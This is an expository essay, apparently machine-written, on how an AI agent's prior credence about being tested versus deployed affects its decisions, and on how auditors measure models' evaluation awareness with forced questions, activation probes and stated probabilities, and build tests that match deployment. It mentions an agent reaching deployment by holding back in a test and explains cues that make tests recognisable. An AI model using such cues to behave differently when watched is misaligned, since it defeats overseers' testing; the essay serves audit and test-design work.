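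Extra exploration helps in other cases, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling. At intervals, the agent picks an environment at random, with probability equal to its current credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were real. Leike and Hutter are wary of relying on exploration. An earlier design, BayesExp, provably does well in the long run under any universal prior, but only by trying things it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For an agent that might be deployed, those actions could do more harm than the ignorance they remove.

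### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent can avoid some of these updating problems by choosing a policy before it has any evidence. A policy states what to do after every possible observation. This is a natural approach for agents that run many times without sharing memories. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) describes two such agents, a program that many users run separately and an agent that somebody simulates before trusting it in the real world.

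The best-known problem of this kind comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. (For an agent, the first exit could be a test and the second a deployment that it reaches only by holding back in the test.)

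If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing would yield 1 and always exiting would yield 0, so he does better by choosing at random.

The puzzle begins when he reaches an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so his credence that he is at the first should apparently be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now recalculates the best p for the rest of the journey, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

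In a follow-up, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein review the replies, most of which recover the original plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue that the driver controls only what he does at this exit, and should treat his behaviour at the other one as fixed. Continuing is then worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.6, and exiting is worth (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 4) = 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan. Another approach assumes that whatever he decides now, he will also do at any later exit. The only stable plan is then to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein remain unconvinced that any of these analyses is the correct one. Updateless decision theorists keep the policy that was best at the start, as the article *absent minded driver dilemma* explains.

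Choosing a policy also removes the undefined update, because the calculation never divides by the probability of an observation. The value of a policy is the sum, over all combinations of a location and an observation, of

P(location and observation) × payoff of the policy's act in that location

If an observation has prior probability zero, its terms in the expected value are zero whatever action the policy assigns to it, so the prior doesn't constrain what the best policy does after that observation. Suppose an agent has a zero prior for deployment, and only deployment can produce a customer record. "Choose B, but A after a customer record" and "always choose B" both have an expected value of 1. The agent may adopt either, and if it adopts the second, it will lose 100 when a record arrives. Piccione and Rubinstein's condition for consistent beliefs has the same gap, since it applies only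 to points that a plan reaches with positive probability.

With a prior of one in a million, and records in one deployment in ten, the first policy is better by 10^-7 × 100.99, or about 0.00001. That is enough for an agent that calculates exactly to choose it. An agent that learned its policy from sampled runs would see a record only once in ten million runs, so it might never learn the difference. If tests can also contain records and deployment has a prior of zero, the best policy requires B after a record.

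Assigning zero probability to one observation can change what an agent should do after a different one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice gets a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the cards are equally likely, always showing the card costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing it costs 25 cents, because Bob's probability stays at 1/2. So she should hide even a low card. If the prior for a high card is h, always showing costs an average of h dollars and never showing costs h² dollars. At h = 0, both cost nothing, so she has no reason to hide a low card.

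### Remote possibilities with enormous stakes

An agent that gives every possibility positive probability faces the opposite danger of letting far-fetched ones dominate its decisions. Suppose it has a credence of 10^-12 in a far-fetched story on which act A leads to a loss of 10^15. The story lowers the expected value of A by 1,000, which outweighs everything else the agent knows about the choice. Anyone could control such an agent by making up a story with large enough stakes.

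With infinitely many hypotheses, the expected values may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that expected utility gives an agent no way to choose between policies if the agent has a prior like AIXI's and its utility is computable, has no upper limit and depends only on what the agent perceives. This happens because the utilities in some series of hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, as *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows for a related case. For instance, if the nth hypothesis had probability 1/2^n and utility 4^n, it would add 2^n to the expected value, and the sum would grow without limit.

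De Blanc's simplest solution is to put an upper and lower limit on utility, which guarantees that all expected values exist. These limits don't always guarantee a best policy, though. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an agent may need to act eventually but always do better by waiting one more step. A utility of 1 − 1/n for acting at step n, and 0 for never acting, would have this effect while staying below 1. The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it.

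Limiting utility has a drawback even when the sums converge. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Their argument uses a chain of gambles that starts with a sure gain of 1. Each step reduces the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and multiplies the prize by ten, so after 1,000 steps the chance is about 0.00004 and the prize is 10^1,000. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure gain, and the same reasoning works for any sure gain and any chance, however tiny. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept this conclusion reckless. A theory that rejects some step is timid, because it lets an agent pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. An agent with limited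 utility is timid in this sense. The remaining option is to deny transitivity, so that one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Another reply is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities when deciding. The agent can keep its positive credence in deployment, update it as usual, and treat it as zero only in the decision. Unlike with a zero prior, later evidence can then bring the credence back above the cut-off. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. With a cut-off of 0.00001, a credence of 0.001 in deployment counts. If the agent divides that credence equally among 1,000 possible customers, each gets 0.000001, and the agent ignores them all.

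De Blanc also suggests a smaller list of hypotheses. Like Hájek's objection about infinite gambles, the problem doesn't arise for a short list of locations with finite payoffs, and describing a far-fetched story doesn't add it to a fixed list. Large stakes can still make a small credence decisive. If B's payoff in deployment were −1,000,000,000, the agent would prefer A at any credence above about 10^-11. A designer who set a floor of one in a million only so that the agent could learn quickly would also make it refuse B from the start, and would need to ask whether deployment really was that likely.

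## Checking a trained model and the tests it is given

A language model's prior isn't written out as a table, where a designer could find the zeros by reading it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "credence in deployment", so an auditor has to decide what to treat as the model's credence before checking whether it is positive. The auditor could use the probabilities the model states, its answers when it has to classify a situation, its internal activity or its choices, but these often imply different credences.

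### Whether a language model has credences

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether norms of coherence apply to a language model depends on how developers trained it. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. If a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states is to predict text, including the false and contradictory parts. Those states may represent the world, but they aren't beliefs and don't have to be coherent. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers gives them the further function of representing the world accurately. The laws of probability then apply to them for the same reason they apply to people's beliefs. For any credences that break those laws, some coherent credences are closer to the truth under the Brier rule, whatever the truth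 is.

To measure a credence in a proposition p, Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities it gives to every way of agreeing and every way of disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If the model gives 0.08 to "yes" and its synonyms, 0.32 to "no" and its synonyms, and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. Because softmax gives every token a positive probability, this formula never yields exactly 0 or 1. By this measure every language model is regular, so an auditor has to check how large a credence is, not just whether it is positive.

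The auditor can also check whether the credences are coherent. Because the formula handles one question at a time, a model's credences might be 0.7 for training, 0.6 for evaluation and 0.02 for deployment, which sum to 1.32. Correcting them needs care because it can create a zero. The closest coherent credences by the Brier measure are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, whereas dividing each number by 1.32 gives about 0.53, 0.45 and 0.015, which keeps the credence in deployment positive.

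Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it fails for a model that can lie. They also doubt that conditionalization is yet a norm for language models, because a model without perception has nothing that clearly counts as evidence. This argument is weaker for agents that run commands and read the results. Even if conditionalization isn't a norm for the model, a program that uses it to update the model's stated credences needs them to be positive. Retraining can raise a credence of zero, which conditionalization can't, because retraining changes the model from outside instead of giving it evidence.

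### What yes-or-no answers measure

Most measurements of whether models can recognise a test use forced choices. *EvalDetectBench* gives twelve models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. For each model, the researchers choose the questions that best bring out its ability to tell the two apart, up to five from a list of twenty. A transcript's score, P(eval), is the share of those questions to which the model answers "evaluation".

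P(eval) measures how often a model answers "evaluation", not the model's credence. Suppose a model has credence 0.4 that a transcript comes from an evaluation and always gives the likelier answer. Asked five times, it answers "deployment" each time, and the transcript scores 0.

The main result is each model's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each commercial developer, the newest model tested scored highest, so later models may do better.

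AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model assigned a credence of 10^-6 to the claim that it was being evaluated in every evaluation transcript, and 10^-9 in every deployment transcript. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though it would be almost certain in every case that it was not being evaluated. A high AUROC therefore shows that the transcripts contain evidence the model can use, but not what prior the model combines with that evidence.

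The wording of the question also affects the answer. On SWE-bench Mini and GDPval, two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin, for the same transcripts. Both answers could be right, since a benchmark can contain a task that somebody once needed done. An auditor therefore has to use the same definition of "evaluation" in the question as in the prior. The questions are also about a transcript, not the model's own location, so a model could be sure that it was itself in a test and still classify half the transcripts as real.

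A model may classify a conversation as an evaluation even when told that it is talking to a real user. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a system prompt that described the conversation as normal use by a real user. The models still classified 15% to 55% of the interactions as evaluations. With an empty system prompt, the rates were similar or higher. Requests in the style of an AI researcher raised the rates by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with requests in an ordinary style.

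These percentages are also frequencies of answers, and a rate of 15% doesn't mean a credence of 0.15, because the instructions told the models to choose the likelier option if they were uncertain. Baek and colleagues expected rates near zero from models that believed the system prompt, but a sensible agent might not believe it. The interactions were tests, and evaluators can also write "this is not a test". If real operators write such a message twice as often as evaluators do, it should lower an agent's credence that it is being evaluated from 0.7 to only about 0.54.

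The same experimenters used 240 prompts to compare models that reason before answering with versions that answer directly. The share of "evaluation" answers rose from 11.7% to 42.5% for Qwen3-80B, from 39.6% to 48.9% for Qwen3-235B and from 50% to 78.2% for Kimi K2. An auditor therefore needs to question a model in the mode it will work in.

It is also unclear how far such answers reflect what a model believes. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to agree more with users, and three became significantly better at detecting signs of evaluation. A model may therefore be responding partly to what the questioner seems to want. *EvalDetectBench* notes that a question mentioning evaluation may itself encourage a model to say it is being evaluated, and the paper does not test whether the models answered honestly.

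### Internal activity, remarks and choices

With open-weight models, researchers can look inside instead of asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a linear probe for each of six models:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation.
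2. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the evaluation prompt from its activity on the deployment prompt.
3. They averaged the 16 differences, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity.
4. They scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

At the best layer, the probe separated real conversations from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. In the Olmo 3 models, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training, the probe already found some separation after pretraining. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, this separation existed before the models had anything that counts as a belief.

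An auditor can convert probe scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples, but the result depends on the mix of examples. If half of them come from tests, the auditor has built in a prior of 0.5 for being in a test, which may be unrelated to the model's own prior.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned being tested. They gave each model 1,000 prompts, generated three replies to each, and had GPT-5.4 rate every reply from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for strategic adaptation to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between the probe scores and these ratings was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction. However, pushing a model's activity towards the evaluation end of the probe raised its average rating, by up to about 1.5 points in the most responsive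 model, so something in that direction can affect what a model says about tests.

A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence about its credence that it is being tested. Comparing how often it mentions testing in different settings is more useful. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, compares how often Beam mentioned being tested in its safety tests and in response to prompts from real conversations. A large gap would have suggested that the tests looked artificial. The rates were similar except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules, where Beam sometimes remarked on the attempt. Reflection cautions that a model that doesn't mention evaluation may still be aware of it.

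An agent's choices can put bounds on its credences. In the earlier choice between the careful act A and the riskier act B, an agent that accepts the stated payoffs chooses A only if its credence that it is deployed is above about 0.000099. If B's payoff in deployment falls to −1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 10^-8. An agent that still chooses B either has a credence below that, doesn't believe the stated payoffs, or values the outcomes differently. Raising the stakes further lowers the bound but never brings it to zero.

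### Why sampling cannot establish a zero

None of the 3,000 replies from Gemma4-31B in Heidari and colleagues' experiment received the top rating. If a model gives a certain kind of reply with probability p, and its replies are independent, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

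For 3,000 independent replies, the bound is about 0.1%. A model at that rate would still give 10,000 such replies in ten million runs. The experiment's bound is looser because each prompt had three replies. If all three replies to a prompt always received the same rating, there would be only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound would be 0.3%. An auditor would need about three million independent replies to lower the bound to one in a million, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

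A Bayesian auditor's high credence that the rate is exactly zero can come almost entirely from comparing zero with rates that were never plausible. Suppose the auditor starts with a credence of 0.5 in zero and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 3,000 replies without an occurrence, the credence in zero is 3,001 / 3,002, or about 0.9997. But if the rate were one in 100,000, the probability of no occurrences in 3,000 replies would still be 0.97, so the data hardly favour zero over that rate.

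Auditors with access to a model's output probabilities can read small ones directly, without sampling. The probabilities a model states in text are much coarser. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models, and the models that answered in text used fewer than 100 distinct values. If a model answers in whole percentages, a credence of 0.1% becomes "0%". This is harmless in a report, but a program that uses the number as a prior will treat it as a real zero. Asking for odds, such as "one in how many?", lets the model give smaller values.

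### Whether models update by the right amount

A small positive prior is useful only if evidence moves it by roughly the right amount. Igoe and colleagues tested this kind of updating with biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces a particular gene's activity in a certain type of cell. They asked for a probability before showing any experimental results, which is a direct way to obtain a prior, and then revealed up to 16 results one at a time.

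They measured each update as the change in the logarithm of the odds, in decibans. Doubling the odds adds about 3 decibans, and multiplying them by ten adds 10. They then compared the size of the updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. The slope of this relation is 1 if the updates are the right size on average, and below 1 if they are too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning. When that model multiplied its odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, and a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained with the Brier rule did best, with a slope of 0.89.

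The order of the evidence affected the models' answers, although conditionalizing on the same evidence gives the same result in any order. The untrained Qwen3 model also combined evidence inconsistently. Its response to a supporting result and a refuting result together differed from the sum of its responses to each alone by 7.54 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. Training reduced the difference to less than 1 deciban in the versions that write their answers. Telling models to start from a prior of 0.5 made their probabilities slightly more accurate but made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones, so a designer can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to set a prior.

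In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found larger errors in an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing poker. Across 1,084 stated beliefs, its updates were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with the correct ones. It also gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. This is a failure to use base rates, which a prior should supply.

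None of these experiments concerned a model's location, and a model might update better or worse on that question. But they show that an auditor can't infer a model's prior from its credence after a message by assuming that it applied Bayes' rule.

Two agents can also state the same probability and respond differently to the same evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it, using an ideal observer for comparison. Suppose an agent reads a notice that 80% of its runs are deployments, and has credence r that the notice is right. Assuming the notice is wrong, the agent considers every deployment rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before seeing any runs, its credence that the next one is a deployment is 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.77 if r = 0.9.

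The agent then reads a log in which only two of ten earlier runs were deployments. Its credence that the notice is right falls from 0.9 to about 0.007. If eight of the ten had been deployments, the credence would have risen to about 0.97. An agent with r = 1 keeps the 80% figure whatever the log contains. So does an agent that strictly obeys an instruction to "assume that 80% of your runs are deployments". It assigns zero probability to the instruction being wrong, even though it assigns every location a positive probability.

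### Tests that match deployment

An agent's credence after an observation also depends on how often tests contain that observation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that runs a system on 1,000 tests and then deploys it 10,000 times. Suppose a certain kind of record appears in 1% of the deployed runs. If the agent knows these numbers and weights all runs equally, its credence that it is deployed after seeing such a record is the number of deployed runs that contain one divided by the total number of runs that do.

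| Share of tests with a record | Tests with a record | Deployed runs with a record | Credence in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

One record among the 1,000 tests removes the certainty in the first row but barely changes the credence. At 1%, the record is equally common in both places and gives no evidence either way, so the agent's credence stays at 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91.

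The agent in the first row has to be certain that no test contains a record. If it gave a 1% chance that a tenth of the tests contain one, it would expect one such test on average, and its credence would be 0.99, as in the second row. Joint regularity requires this sort of doubt unless the agent has good grounds to rule such tests out.

The first row means that the tests give their designer no direct information about how the system behaves when it sees a record. Kovařík and colleagues show that when deployment contains observations that are very unlikely in tests, running more tests of the same kind may not make testing more informative. The designer therefore has to add the missing observations to the tests.

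Replaying randomly chosen real sessions is one way to do that, but it can miss rare observations. In 1,000 replays, the chance of missing an observation is about 0.004% if it occurs in 1% of sessions and about 90% if it occurs in one session in 10,000. The sampling bound also applies here, so an observation that never appears in the 1,000 replays could still occur in up to about 0.3% of sessions, or 30 of the 10,000 deployed runs.

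Designers can add rare observations deliberately, as in the last row, but this can make tests recognisable in another way. Suppose two unrelated kinds of record each appear in 10% of tests and 1% of deployed runs. About ten tests will contain both, compared with one deployed run, so an agent that sees both should have a credence of only 1/11, or about 0.09, that it is deployed. Something similar happened with the prompts that Baek and colleagues used. Four models agreed that 20 of the 240 prompts were evaluations, and those prompts packed every relevant consideration into one dense paragraph, whereas practitioners tend to ask about one problem at a time. Running 10,000 tests with each kind of record in 1% of them would also bring the credence after a single record to 0.5, without making the combination more common in tests than in deployment, but at ten times the cost.

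A replayed conversation can also contain traces of the model that took part in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, that model's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in P(eval), and every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. The paper recommends using deployment conversations from the tested model's own family.

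### Setting a floor

A designer can set a floor for a single prior in the same way as for a credal set, by deciding how much evidence should bring the credence in deployment to one half. If that should take n independent observations, each r times as likely in deployment as elsewhere, the floor is

1 / (1 + r^n)

With r = 2 and n = 10, this is 1 / 1,025, or just under 0.001. The table shows how many observations an agent needs to raise its credence from each of three floors to at least one half.

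| Floor | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 73 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.000001 | 145 | 20 | 6 |

The observations must be independent given the location. Ten details copied from a single file may provide no more evidence than one of them. If their combined likelihood ratio is 2, they raise a credence of 0.001 only to about 0.002.

An agent with a higher floor learns faster that it is deployed, but it is also easier to mislead when it isn't. There is a limit to how often this can happen:

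1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability in deployment divided by its probability elsewhere.
2. To average this ratio over what an agent outside deployment sees, multiply it by the probability elsewhere, which cancels, and add up the results. What remains is a sum of probabilities in deployment, so the average is at most 1.
3. To go from 0.001 to one half, the agent needs evidence with a ratio of at least 999. If more than one agent in 999 had such evidence, the average would be greater than 1.

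Ville's inequality extends this limit to an agent that keeps collecting evidence for as long as it likes. With a floor of 0.001, at most about 0.1% of agents outside deployment will ever reach a credence of one half in being deployed, provided they use the correct likelihoods and update by the right amount.

The experiments on updating cast doubt on the last condition. If a model overreacted to evidence about its location as much as the untrained Qwen3 model did to biological evidence, results that justified multiplying its odds by about 2.5 would raise its credence from 0.001 to one half. Lowering the floor would be a poor remedy, because the same model would also overreact to evidence against deployment.

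The likelihoods also need a minimum, because joint regularity concerns combinations of a location and an observation. If an observation has a probability of at least 0.0005 in every location, it can be at most 2,000 times as likely in one location as in another. That single observation can then raise a credence in deployment from 0.001 to at most about 0.67.

Training may not preserve small credences. Suppose the correct credence is 0.001 and the model states 0. Under the Brier rule, which Igoe and colleagues used for the models that write their answers, the expected extra penalty is 0.001², or one in a million, so the model has almost no incentive to keep the credence positive. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty would be infinite. They used that rule for a version that outputs a number directly, and it sized its updates less accurately, with a slope of 0.41. Because the two versions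 also differed in how they gave their answers, the experiment doesn't show which rule a designer should prefer.

It is simpler to apply the floor in the software that handles the model's credences. For k locations and a floor f, with kf less than 1, the formula is

P_new(L) = (1 − kf) × P_old(L) + f

With three locations and a floor of 0.001, the faulty prior of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 becomes about 0.666, 0.333 and 0.001. The software should apply the formula once, before the first message, because reapplying the floor after every update would erase evidence against deployment. For example, 20 messages each twice as likely in a test should lower a credence of 0.001 to about 10^-9, and ten messages each twice as likely in deployment should then raise it to only about 10^-6. With the floor reapplied each time, those ten messages would raise it to about 0.75.
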